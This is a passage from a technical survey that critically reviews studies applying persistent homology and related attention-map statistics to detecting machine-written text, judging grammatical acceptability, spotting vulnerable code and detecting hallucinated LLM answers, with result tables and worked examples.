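| Too few sources | The interval widens sharply when whole sources are drawn, or one source accounts for most of the effect |

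## Tests on grammar, machine-written text and code

In most tests of attention topology from 2021 to 2024, researchers summarise the attention maps of an encoder such as BERT as a list of numbers and train a small classifier on it. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the encoders are small by current standards and the machine-written texts come from GPT-2 and GROVER, two generators from 2019. The studies still help to show what the summaries measure, especially when read alongside AlMarri's more recent comparison of H0 with simpler statistics from the same maps.

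### Machine-written text

In 2021, Kushnareva and colleagues computed three groups of features for each BERT head:

- **Graph counts.** At several fixed weight cut-offs, they counted the components and loops of the undirected graph. In the directed graph they counted edges, directed cycles and strongly connected components, which are groups in which arrows lead from every token to every other.
- **Barcode features.** From the H0 and H1 barcodes of the Rips complex, they took the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the entropy, and the numbers of bars that begin or end before or after a threshold.
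- **Pattern distances.** They measured how far each map is from fixed patterns in which every token attends to the previous token, the next token, the classification token, the separator or the punctuation marks.

Only the barcode features come from persistent homology. The component and loop counts are Betti numbers of a plain graph, while the edge counts, directed counts and pattern distances aren't homology at all. For two unweighted graphs with edge sets E and E′, the pattern distance is

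$$d = \sqrt{\frac{|E \,\triangle\, E'|}{|E| + |E'|}},$$

where E △ E′ contains the edges found in only one of the two graphs. The next-token pattern on five tokens has four edges. A head with those four edges and four others is at distance √(4/12), or 0.58, from it. Identical graphs are at distance 0, and graphs with no edge in common are at distance 1.

Each of the three datasets contained equal numbers of human and machine texts. The first paired web pages with text from GPT-2 Small, the second paired Amazon reviews with text from GPT-2 XL, and the third paired news articles with text from GROVER, a model built to write news. Kushnareva and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on each group of features. The table shows the percentage of test texts each method labelled correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

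| Method | Web pages | Reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT, only the output layer trained | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| BERT's estimate of how acceptable the text is | 78.8 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| BERT, fully fine-tuned | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Graph counts | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode features | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Pattern distances | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
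| All three groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

The gain of up to 10 percent that the paper highlights is over the weaker baselines. Compared with fully fine-tuned BERT, the combined features did 1.0 point worse on web pages, 1.0 point better on reviews and 0.7 points better on news. No method did well on reviews or news.

Pattern distances scored 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than barcode features on all three sources. These margins are small, since a score on 8,000 test texts has a standard error of about 0.5 points. But the results give no evidence that homology adds information about these texts beyond a comparison with five simple patterns.

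Text length could have helped the classifier a little. Kushnareva and colleagues cut all texts to 128 tokens, which doesn't equalise texts that were already shorter. The human web texts averaged 593 in length with a standard deviation of 177, and the machine texts averaged 515 with a standard deviation of 322. If these are token counts with a roughly normal distribution, about 11 percent of the machine texts but under 1 percent of the human ones had fewer than 128 tokens. Labelling every short text "machine" and every other text "human" would then be right about 56 percent of the time, so length can't explain a score of 87.7.

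Most of the classifier's accuracy came from one feature, the sum of the H0 bar lengths. With that feature alone, it reached 82 percent on the web pages. In the heads that Kushnareva and colleagues show as examples, this sum tends to be lower for human texts, which means the minimum spanning tree has stronger links. They conclude that BERT concentrates its attention on the "skeleton" of a human text and spreads it more evenly over a machine-written one. The largest weight in each row of the attention map might show the same difference, but they didn't test this.

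They also tested whether a classifier trained on GPT-2 Small would recognise texts from the three larger GPT-2 models, the largest of which has about 13 times as many parameters. The graph counts lost less accuracy than the other methods. All four models belong to one family, with the same training data and the same way of choosing words, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would recognise text from an unrelated generator.

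Two more recent detectors use either persistent homology or attention maps, but not both. *Short-PHD* (2025) applies persistent homology to the vectors that represent the tokens. *AEyeDE* (2026) gives attention maps to a neural network as images.

### Acceptable and unacceptable sentences

Cherniavskii and colleagues applied the same three groups of features to grammar in 2022. They used the datasets CoLA for English, ItaCoLA for Italian and DaLAJ for Swedish. The unacceptable sentences in DaLAJ contain errors typical of language learners. For each language, they fine-tuned a BERT model on the training sentences, extracted its attention maps, and trained a logistic regression on either the mean H0 death of each head or all the features. CoLA has two test sets, one with sentences from the same publications as the training data and one from other publications. The scores are Matthews correlations.

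| Test sentences | BERT's own output | Mean H0 deaths | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, same sources | 0.580 | 0.635 | 0.725 |
| English, other sources | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| Italian, development set | 0.351 | 0.361 | 0.597 |
| Italian, test set | 0.382 | 0.370 | 0.424 |
| Swedish, development set | 0.462 | 0.542 | 0.442 |
| Swedish, test set | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.478 |

The features' gain of 0.145 on familiar English sources shrinks to 0.029 on new ones. AlMarri's 95 percent interval for a BERT classifier on nearly the same new sentences is 0.464 to 0.623, so a difference of 0.029 could easily be chance. In Italian, the gain falls from 0.246 on the development set to 0.042 on the test set. With XLM-R, a multilingual model, the features raised the Italian development score from 0.397 to 0.683 but lowered the test score from 0.434 to 0.398.

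In a further experiment in the paper's appendix, Cherniavskii and colleagues compressed the features into 100 principal components, which are weighted combinations of features that vary together, and chose the settings by cross-validation on the training sentences. The score dropped from 0.725 to 0.632 on familiar sources, but only from 0.565 to 0.558 on new ones. Most of the large English gain on familiar sources therefore depends on details of the classifier.

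Without fine-tuning, a linear layer on BERT's output scored 0.037 on familiar sources and 0.082 on new ones, while the features from its attention maps scored 0.420 on both. BERT's attention maps therefore contain information about grammar before the model is trained on acceptability, but ordinary fine-tuning extracts more of it.

*Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova, 2023) extended this work to Russian and added two features, the matching number and chordality. The matching number is the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share a token. Chordality records whether every ring of four or more tokens has an edge between two tokens that aren't neighbours in the ring. A chordal graph has no loops in its Rips complex, so chordality is related to H1. But a graph with no Rips loops isn't always chordal, because a ring without such an edge creates no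 Rips loop if all its tokens link to a sink.

In Proskurina and colleagues' English tests, the extended features again helped BERT on familiar sources but not on new ones. The score rose from 0.634 for fine-tuned BERT to 0.726 on familiar sources, but fell from 0.561 to 0.556 on new sources and from 0.509 to 0.469 on a further test set with hidden labels. They tried 60 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on the familiar sources, so the score for those sentences is likely to be too high. RoBERTa, a larger English model, gained almost nothing on familiar sources (0.692 to 0.695). In Russian, the two models gained 0.058 and 0.064 on familiar sources, and 0.002 and 0.028 on new ones. On the Russian test set, the differences ranged from −0.02 to +0.02.

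Proskurina and colleagues also report that a classifier using the features finds far more of the unacceptable sentences. In English, it caught 73.0 percent of syntactic errors, up from 55.6 percent, but it recognised 84.5 percent of acceptable sentences, down from 94.3 percent. A classifier that labelled more sentences "unacceptable" would change both numbers this way, so the higher detection rate isn't by itself evidence that the features carry more information about syntax.

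*Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya, 2022) reduces the features to the numbers of components and loops in the plain graph at six cut-offs. This gives 1,728 numbers per sentence across all 144 heads of a fine-tuned BERT. These features scored 0.549 on CoLA's development sentences, compared with 0.559 for BERT itself, and 0.508 on the hidden test set, compared with BERT's 0.492. They scored 0.812 on film reviews, compared with BERT's 0.833, and 0.950 on spam messages, compared with 0.941, a difference of one message out of 556.

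Scores close to BERT's from Betti numbers alone sound like strong support for topology. By the loop formula for plain graphs, however,

$$\beta_1 - \beta_0 = \text{edges} - \text{tokens}.$$

At any cut-off, a linear classifier can subtract the zeroth Betti number from the first to get the number of edges minus the number of tokens. The number of edges is the number of token pairs whose attention weight exceeds the cut-off in at least one direction. Testing whether the Betti numbers add anything to these counts would require training a second classifier on the counts alone.

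### Comparing two sentences with RTD

Another test of acceptability uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. Cherniavskii and colleagues give the example of "Cheryl had trained Tara", which is acceptable, and "Cheryl had murmured Tara", which is not. They tried two ways of choosing the acceptable sentence from a head's attention maps, without fine-tuning the model. The simpler one picks the sentence with the lower mean H0 death. The other uses Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which compares two distance tables whose points correspond one to one.

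The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the original use of RTD, which was to compare how two networks represent the same inputs. Cherniavskii and colleagues instead use it to compare two sentences' maps from the same head. They match the sentences' tokens by position, and if one sentence has more tokens, they cut the extra ones from its end.

RTD(a, b) compares the two maps, a and b. At each threshold, the shared links are those present in both graphs. A feature begins when a link in b joins two groups of tokens that the shared links leave separate. It ends when the shared links join those groups too. In one head, a link at 0.47 in the second sentence's graph joins "murmured" (matched with "trained") to a group of four tokens: "Tara", the full stop and the two special tokens. The shared links don't make that connection until 0.65, so this feature contributes 0.65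 − 0.47 = 0.18. RTD is the sum of all such contributions.

A case with three tokens shows both directions of the comparison:

| Pair of tokens | Distance in a | Distance in b | Link shared from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2–3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1–3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Token 3 joins the other two at 0.4 in a, at 0.6 in b, and at 0.7 through shared links. So RTD(a, b) is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and RTD(b, a) is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Cherniavskii and colleagues choose sentence a when RTD(a, b) is smaller than RTD(b, a), as it is here. The mean H0 death leads to the same choice, because it is 0.35 for a and 0.45 for b.

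The agreement is no accident. Let S_a and S_b be the sums of the H0 deaths in the two maps, and let S_ab be the sum for the shared links, whose distances are the larger of the two in each pair. At every threshold, the number of open features of the kind just described is the number of components in the shared graph minus the number in b. Adding this up over all thresholds gives S_ab − S_b. In the construction that Cherniavskii and colleagues use, loops in b without a counterpart among the shared links add a further amount L_b, which is never negative. Therefore

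$$\mathrm{RTD}(a,b) = S_{ab} - S_b + L_b,$$

$$\mathrm{RTD}(a,b) - \mathrm{RTD}(b,a) = S_a - S_b + L_b - L_a.$$

If the loops contribute equally in both directions, only the difference between S_a and S_b remains. For sentences with the same number of tokens, choosing by RTD then always gives the same result as choosing by the mean H0 death, which takes much less computation.

The equation also shows that RTD can be 0 for two different maps. If every distance in a is at most as large as the corresponding distance in b, every link of b is already a shared link, and RTD(a, b) is 0 however much shorter the distances in a are. A value of 0 in one direction therefore can't establish that two representations are equivalent, although the survey describes 0 as indicating equivalence.

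### Human-level accuracy on BLiMP

BLiMP is a benchmark of 67 types of minimal pair, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of each type. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the methods of Cherniavskii and colleagues chose the acceptable sentence. Both models have 144 attention heads.

| Heads used | BERT, mean H0 death | BERT, RTD | RoBERTa, mean H0 death | RoBERTa, RTD |
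|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, by majority vote | 64.8 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| The best single head | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| The best head for each phenomenon | 81.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| A selected group, by majority vote | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

The highest score, 88.9, is slightly above the human annotators' 88.6. Scores from RTD and the mean H0 death differ by at most 1.5 points, as one would expect if loops rarely change the choice. RTD took 15.7 hours on the whole benchmark, and the mean H0 death took 2.4 hours.

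The score of 88.9 depends on labelled pairs. Cherniavskii and colleagues used the scripts that produced BLiMP to generate up to 100 extra pairs for each of the 67 types, removed any overlap with the benchmark, and searched for the group of heads that did best on these pairs. The search also chose between two scoring rules for each head, which may mean that for some heads a higher value marked the acceptable sentence. They ran the experiment five times and reported the highest accuracy. Without selection, RoBERTa's heads scored 74.3. An earlier method that needs no labelled pairs scored 85.4 with the same model. It scores a sentence by how well the model predicts its words when they are hidden.

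Cherniavskii and colleagues acknowledge that selecting heads may contradict the original task, which evaluates models without supervision. They say they wanted to find the heads that contribute most and study their linguistic roles, and they changed none of the model's parameters. They add that selection makes it possible to use a single head or a group of 9 to 59 instead of all 144. When they varied the number of extra pairs, one pair was enough for an accuracy above 80 percent for some phenomena, though the selected groups became more stable with more pairs.

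This is a good defence of using selection to find heads worth studying. Because the extra pairs don't overlap with BLiMP, the selected heads also had to work on new sentences. But the score of 88.9 still isn't comparable with those of methods that used no labelled pairs. A fair comparison would give those methods the same 6,700 pairs, for example to learn how to weight each word's probability. The 0.3-point lead over people is also so small that correcting for reporting the best of five runs could erase it.

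### Vulnerable code

In 2024, Snopov and Golubinsky tested whether topological features of attention maps could identify vulnerable functions in C code from two open-source projects, QEMU and FFmpeg. They used samples of fewer than 150 tokens and a BERT-type model trained on code. They computed the mean, variance and maximum of the persistences, the number of points, and the entropy, separately for H0 and H1, and gave these values to a classifier.

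| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Topological features, logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Topological features, boosted decision trees | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Topological features, support vector machine | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Code model without fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Code model with fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The F1 score combines the share of vulnerable samples that a method finds with the share of the samples it flags that are vulnerable. The fine-tuned code model did clearly better than the features. The features beat the code model without fine-tuning, but that model is a very weak baseline because it labelled fewer than half of the samples correctly, which could happen if its output layer was untrained.

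One feature is the number of points in the H0 diagram, which equals the number of tokens minus 1, so all three classifiers received the exact length of each sample. Long functions have more room for mistakes, so length could explain part of the result. A classifier trained on token count alone would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't include one.

### H0 against simple attention statistics

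AlMarri compared H0 features with plain summaries of attention, such as row entropy, on CoLA, which none of the studies described so far did. The attention maps came from a BERT model fine-tuned for one epoch on the 8,551 training sentences. After removing duplicates and sentences with conflicting labels, AlMarri trained the classifiers on 8,517 sentences and tested them on 521 from the same sources and 497 from other sources.

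One classifier used ten summaries of the H0 deaths for each head: the mean, standard deviation, five quantiles, maximum, sum and entropy. The other used the four simple statistics per head from the previous section, which include row entropy and the largest weight in each row. Both were logistic regressions with the same fixed settings, and AlMarri did not select heads or tune anything. The scores are again Matthews correlations.

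| Method | Inputs | Same sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 features | 1,440 | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Attention statistics | 576 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT's own output | – | 0.599 | 0.545 |
| Text length | 1 or 3 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

H0 came last of the three attention-based methods in both tests. On the new sources, its accuracy was 76.5 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for the attention statistics, a difference of about 15 sentences.

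AlMarri computed intervals for the differences by resampling the sentences and scoring the methods on the same samples. On new sources, H0 scored 0.070 below the attention statistics (95 percent interval −0.140 to 0.001) and 0.107 below BERT (−0.174 to −0.041). On familiar sources, both intervals included 0.

The interval of −0.140 to 0.001 just includes 0, so the data don't establish that H0 is worse than the attention statistics, but they are evidence against any sizeable advantage for H0. In a check with stricter rules about labels and spelling, AlMarri dropped two more of the new-source sentences, and the interval became −0.148 to −0.002. Whether the interval includes 0 therefore depends on two sentences, so it matters little. Resampling whole publications, which AlMarri did only for BERT's score, might widen the interval.

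The experiment has several other limits:

- It covers one English data set and one BERT checkpoint, with a single fit of each classifier.
- It tests H0 alone, from maps symmetrised with the mean. It doesn't test loops, directed constructions, or H0 and the statistics together.
- The H0 features, the attention statistics and the predictions made from them are not in the released records. Others can recompute BERT's scores and the length results, but they can't regenerate the scores of 0.438 and 0.508 from those records.

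In Cherniavskii and colleagues' study, by contrast, the mean H0 death scored slightly higher than BERT on new sources (0.542 against 0.536). They symmetrised with the maximum, used one number per head instead of ten, and compared against a BERT model trained for four passes instead of one. AlMarri cautions against comparing scores across different set-ups. Still, neither study found a clear gain from H0 on new English sources.

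### What the features respond to

Cherniavskii and colleagues estimated how much each principal component of their English features changed the classifier's output. The first component had about five times the influence of the next (3.18 against 0.60). It consists mainly of edge counts, counts of connected components and the average number of links per token, which is an edge count divided by the number of tokens, all from the heads of the last layer. Another of the six most influential components is the length of the sentence.

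Using the first component alone, their classifier scored 0.609 on familiar sources, compared with 0.580 for BERT, but 0.482 on new sources, compared with 0.536 for BERT. They point out that fine-tuning changes the last layer most. The classifier may therefore have picked up what BERT learned about the training sources during fine-tuning, which would explain why so much of the gain disappears on new ones.

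Edge counts, H0 deaths and the differences these researchers describe all depend strongly on how concentrated attention is. Proskurina and colleagues find that acceptable sentences tend to have most of their attention on a single token, usually the main verb, while the weights in unacceptable sentences are more even. Kushnareva and colleagues describe the same contrast between human and machine texts. Row entropy and the largest weight in each row measure concentration directly, and in AlMarri's experiment a classifier that included both did at least as well as H0.

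There is little evidence that loops add much. Kushnareva and colleagues note that leaving out the H1 barcodes and the directed cycles saves a lot of time and lowers accuracy only slightly. In Perez and Reinauer's comparison, filling the triangles hardly improved the CoLA score. None of these studies reports a classifier trained on H1 alone.

Kushnareva and colleagues tested what linguistic information the features keep by training classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from one head at a time. The features kept some information about sentence length and syntax tree depth, though often less than the head's original output did. Accuracy fell sharply on most tasks that concerned meaning. This is consistent with how the features are built, since a diagram doesn't record which words its points stand for. It is also consistent with the Swedish results, where many of the errors are wrong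 word choices and the full set of features did no better than BERT.

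## Tests on hallucinated answers

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the material the model received. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system adds documents to the prompt, an answer is a hallucination if those documents don't support it. When the question comes without documents, a wrong answer is a hallucination.

Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

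### How answers get their labels

People labeled two of the data sets, RAGTruth and FAVA. RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported passages in each text, and Samaga and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains at least one such passage. A longer summary has more chances to contain an error, so length alone may predict the label.

For other data, researchers use a second language model to judge the answers. Bazarova and colleagues combine this with word matching on CoQA and SQuAD, two sets of questions about passages. An answer that matches the reference exactly counts as grounded. An answer that shares little wording with the reference and contains none of the accepted answers goes to GPT-4o, and counts as hallucinated if GPT-4o also classifies it that way. Answers in between get no label, which makes the task easier. This labelling also favours detectors that measure copying,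 because SQuAD's reference answers are phrases from the passage.

Three team members labelled about 100 answers from each data set, and pairs of them agreed on 81 percent of answers on average. Where all three agreed, GPT-4o gave the same label for 81 percent of answers on CoQA and 85 percent on SQuAD. Unanimous cases are probably easier, so GPT-4o may do worse on the rest.

The labels can also vary a lot between studies. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Samaga and colleagues used the same judge on the same questions and got 711, 91 and 15 answers in three classes, apparently hallucinated, correct and unclear. They give the 2025 paper's split as roughly 500, 250 and 80. The two teams generated their answers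 at different temperatures (a setting for how random the model's word choice is), so the answers differed as well as the judgements.

### TOHA: how closely an answer is tied to the prompt

Bazarova and colleagues built TOHA, a detector for answers that should rest on a passage in the prompt. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Take the attention map for the prompt and the answer together, and set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the weight between them.
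2. Set all distances between prompt tokens to 0, which turns the prompt into a single point.
3. Compute the H0 deaths and add them up. The total is the length of the shortest set of links that attaches every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens.
4. Divide by the number of answer tokens, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. If one gives 0.8 of its attention to a word in the passage and the other gives 0.7 to another word, their distances from the prompt are 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is 0.25. If their largest weights are instead 0.5 and 0.4, both on the first token of the prompt, the score is 0.55.

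A token's distance from the prompt depends only on its largest single attention weight there, not on the total. A token with a weight of 0.04 on each of 20 relevant words in the prompt is at distance 0.96, even though 80 percent of its attention goes to those words.

The score is also close to a statistic that can be computed without topology: 1 minus the average of each answer token's largest attention weight to an earlier token. Linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most connects the whole answer to the prompt, so the score can't exceed this statistic. The two are equal if every one of these largest weights is at least 0.5.

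TOHA needs a small labelled set, 100 answers in the main tests, to choose its heads. It ranks the heads by how much higher their average score is for hallucinated answers than for grounded ones. It then averages the scores of the top heads, using whichever number from 1 to 10 works best on those answers. The table shows AUROC on held-out answers, with human labels for MS MARCO (long answers to search questions) and CNN/DM (news summaries), both from RAGTruth:

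| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Compared with eight other methods, TOHA scored best or tied for best in 15 of these 21 cases. One of the other methods, SelfCheckGPT, generates extra answers and checks whether they agree. With 20 extra answers, it scored higher than TOHA on CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B (0.95 against 0.84), but TOHA is about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT with only one extra answer.

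The scores are much higher on CoQA and SQuAD than on the two sets with human labels. Bazarova and colleagues attribute this to answer length, since false tokens are a small part of a long answer. Removing unclear cases from CoQA and SQuAD probably contributes too.

### Heads that copy

The same few heads, four in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B, separated hallucinated from grounded answers on three data sets. Many of the heads that TOHA often selects are among their model's 25 strongest copying heads. A copying head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. If there is no earlier occurrence, it tends to attend to the first token.

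Bazarova and colleagues saw this fallback in hallucinated answers, which often attend strongly to the first token in these heads. Since the first token is part of the prompt, attention to it lowers the score just as attention to the passage does. Hallucinated answers therefore score higher than grounded ones only if their links are weaker overall, as in the two-token example.

TOHA can also work without labelled answers. With Llama-2-7B, averaging the scores of the four strongest copying heads gave 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO, almost the same as with selected heads. With Mistral-7B it gave 0.77 and 0.66, clearly lower than the 0.89 and 0.76 in the table.

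TOHA may mostly measure how strongly an answer copies from its prompt. That is useful when answers should stay close to a source, but a correct paraphrase could look unsupported. Its modest scores on XSum, where the model condenses a news article into one sentence, fit this explanation.

Treating the prompt as one point greatly improves detection because it separates the prompt from the answer. When Bazarova and colleagues used the H0 total for the whole map instead, AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.90 to 0.75 in one model and 0.60 in the other. On MS MARCO it fell below chance, to 0.38 and 0.37.

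The TOHA paper also trained classifiers on several features from all heads. On CoQA with Mistral-7B, TOHA scored 0.98, compared with 0.77 for attention entropy, 0.69 for standard topological features and 0.61 for attention to the first token. On MS MARCO with Llama-2-7B, TOHA scored 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of the prompt and the answer. Most of the methods compared with TOHA don't separate the prompt from the answer.

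A closer comparison is the share of attention that goes to the prompt, a feature from an earlier detector called Lookback Lens. With the same procedure for selecting heads, it scored 0.76 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.90 for TOHA. But it uses average weights, while TOHA depends on the largest ones. Bazarova and colleagues didn't test the largest weight that each answer token gives to an earlier token. That test would show whether the spanning tree adds anything.

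### Zigzag persistence

TOHA treats each head separately. HalluZig, the detector by Samaga and colleagues, follows loops from one layer to the next. A link in one layer may be missing from the next, so HalluZig uses zigzag persistence, which allows removals as well as additions. Between the graphs of two successive layers, HalluZig inserts their union, which contains every link found in either:

$$G_1 \subseteq G_1 \cup G_2 \supseteq G_2 \subseteq G_2 \cup G_3 \supseteq G_3$$

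Both layers' loops also exist in the union, so one can check there whether a loop in one layer is the same as a loop in the next. Take four tokens a, b, c and d and three layers with four links each:

| Stage | Links | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | ab, bc, cd, da | square abcd |
| Union of layers 1 and 2 | ab, bc, cd, da | square abcd |
| Layer 2 | ab, bc, cd, da | square abcd |
| Union of layers 2 and 3 | ab, bc, cd, da, ac | square abcd, triangle abc |
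| Layer 3 | ab, bc, cd, ac | triangle abc |

The triangle counts as a loop because HalluZig uses graphs without filling in their triangles. The barcode has two bars: the square's runs from layer 1 to the union of layers 2 and 3, and the triangle's runs from that union to layer 3. If layer 3 had kept the link da instead of gaining ac, a single bar would run through all three layers. Each layer has one loop in both cases, so zigzag persistence can distinguish the two cases but counting loops layer by layer can't. Births and deaths are positions in the sequence of layers, not attention weights.

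HalluZig averages the heads of each layer, keeps the largest 10 percent of the weights as links, and computes the zigzag barcode for loops. It discards loops that last fewer than five layers and turns the rest into a persistence image, a Betti curve or an entropy value. It then trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees.

Samaga and colleagues expected hallucinations to produce many short-lived loops, but their filter removes those loops, so the classifier can detect them only indirectly, when there are fewer long-lived loops than usual.

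### HalluZig's results

The main tables give the best of several runs with different random seeds, and an appendix gives the averages of five runs for most data sets. For persistence images, the best of the three summaries in most of these tests, the AUROC values are:

| Data and model | Best run | Average | Best attention-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7b | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723, attention score |
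| RAGTruth summaries, Llama-2-7b | 0.734 | not given | 0.542, attention score |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8b | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748, Laplacian eigenvalues |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3b | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694, attention eigenvalues |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8b | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589, Laplacian eigenvalues |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3b | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.581, attention score |

On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, HalluZig's average is below the best rival for both models. On TruthfulQA it stays ahead.

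The attention score is a weak baseline on FAVA and RAGTruth. It comes from the LLM-Check detector, averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself, and uses no labelled answers for training. For FAVA, Samaga and colleagues took the score's result from the LLM-Check paper instead of running it on their own test passages.

The FAVA test is also small. HalluZig's accuracy and F1 score in the best run with Llama-2-7b imply 92 test passages, 56 of them hallucinated, so the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Labelling every passage "hallucinated" would give an F1 score of 0.757, compared with HalluZig's best of 0.807.

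Samaga and colleagues report that the first 70 percent of the layers give over 98 percent of the final F1 score for Llama-3-8b and Vicuna-7b. The constant label also weakens this claim about depth, because on a similar mix of passages it would reach 92 to 94 percent of those models' best F1 scores without using any layers.

The comparison with spectral features has a different problem, because two papers report very different scores for them. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8b, the Laplacian eigenvalues scored 0.829 in the paper by Binkowski and colleagues, but only 0.589 when Samaga and colleagues ran the method. Samaga's group attributes the gap mainly to its unbalanced labels and also mentions the different temperature. A test set with a fifth of the answers would contain only about 18 correct ones.

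Samaga and colleagues write that all the scores for rival methods in this comparison come from their own experiments. Yet six of the twelve match scores in the earlier paper to three decimals, which is very unlikely with new answers and new labels. If those six were copied, they were not measured on the same answers as HalluZig's scores. The two Laplacian scores for Llama-3.1-8b are not among the six.

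### Shared links as a simpler explanation

HalluZig keeps a fixed share of the weights, so the number of loops in a layer follows from the text length and the number of connected components. A similar formula covers loops that last. In a bare graph, a loop survives from layer i to layer j only if all its links do, so the number of independent loops that last from i to j is

$$E_{ij} - n + C_{ij},$$

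where E is the number of links present in every layer from i to j, n is the number of tokens, and C is the number of components that these shared links form. In the example, layers 1 and 2 share four links that connect all four tokens, which gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 loop. Layers 2 and 3 share only ab, bc and cd, which gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

A 200-token text has 19,900 pairs of different tokens, so the top 10 percent is 1,990 links. If two layers share 1,500 links and these connect all the tokens, 1,301 loops survive. An attention sink easily connects all the tokens, because its links to them should be among the strongest in the map. C is then 1, and the number of surviving loops is the number of shared links minus 199.

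HalluZig's signal could therefore come from how many strong links one layer shares with the next. Testing this would require an edge-overlap baseline: a classifier trained on text length and the number of links shared by each run of layers. Samaga and colleagues don't report one. If HalluZig outperformed this baseline on the same texts, the improvement would have to come from the component counts.

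HalluZig's strongest evidence for zigzag persistence is a comparison with ordinary persistent homology computed separately for each layer. HalluZig's F1 score was 12.78 percent higher. This suggests that changes between layers carry useful information, which the single-layer version lacks. An edge-overlap baseline would also have that information, so the comparison doesn't show that zigzag persistence is needed to use it.

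Text length is another possible explanation. A connected graph that keeps 10 percent of the weights has 1,791 loops for 200 tokens and 7,581 for 400. Persistence entropy tends to rise with the number of loops, so length could account for part of its average AUROC of 0.704 on FAVA. Length is a less likely explanation on RAGTruth, where entropy was near chance (0.515) but persistence images scored 0.734. A classifier trained on token counts would show how well length alone predicts hallucination in both data sets.

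Samaga and colleagues also trained the classifier on barcodes from one model and tested it on another. It beat the attention score by 3 percent when trained on Vicuna-7b and tested on Llama-3-8b, and by 7 percent in the other direction. They suggest that different models may show similar topological dynamics when hallucinating. But FAVA's labels are attached to fixed passages, so both models processed the same texts, and an effect of text length would also transfer.

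On RAGTruth, attention maps from two substitute models worked about as well as those from Llama-2-7b, which generated the summaries. Llama-2-13b scored 0.729 and Mistral-7b 0.745, compared with 0.734 for Llama-2-7b. If the loops reflected faulty reasoning in the model that wrote a summary, one would expect them to be weaker when a different model reads it. The result fits better with the loops reflecting a property of the text, such as its wording or how closely it follows the article.

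### Spectral features and sink scores

The main rival to topology is LapEigvals, the method of Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, which treats an attention map as a directed graph and uses the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. They define the Laplacian as D − A, where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix with the average attention each token receives from itself and later tokens. Under the causal mask, the Laplacian's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, like those of the attention map itself:

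$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{n} a_{ui} \;-\; a_{ii}$$

Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself. These values don't depend on how the links form groups or loops, unlike the eigenvalues of a symmetrised Laplacian. In a three-token map with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the eigenvalues are −0.30, −0.05 and 0.

LapEigvals takes the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on those numbers. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored between 0.791 and 0.889 on six sets of questions and beat the other attention-based methods on five. GPT-4o-mini produced all the labels.

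Under this formula, a method that keeps the largest eigenvalues will tend to leave out the strongest attention sink, the first token. That token's weight on itself is always 1, so its eigenvalue can't be above 0. Even if all later tokens put 0.8 of their attention on it, its eigenvalue is about −0.2.

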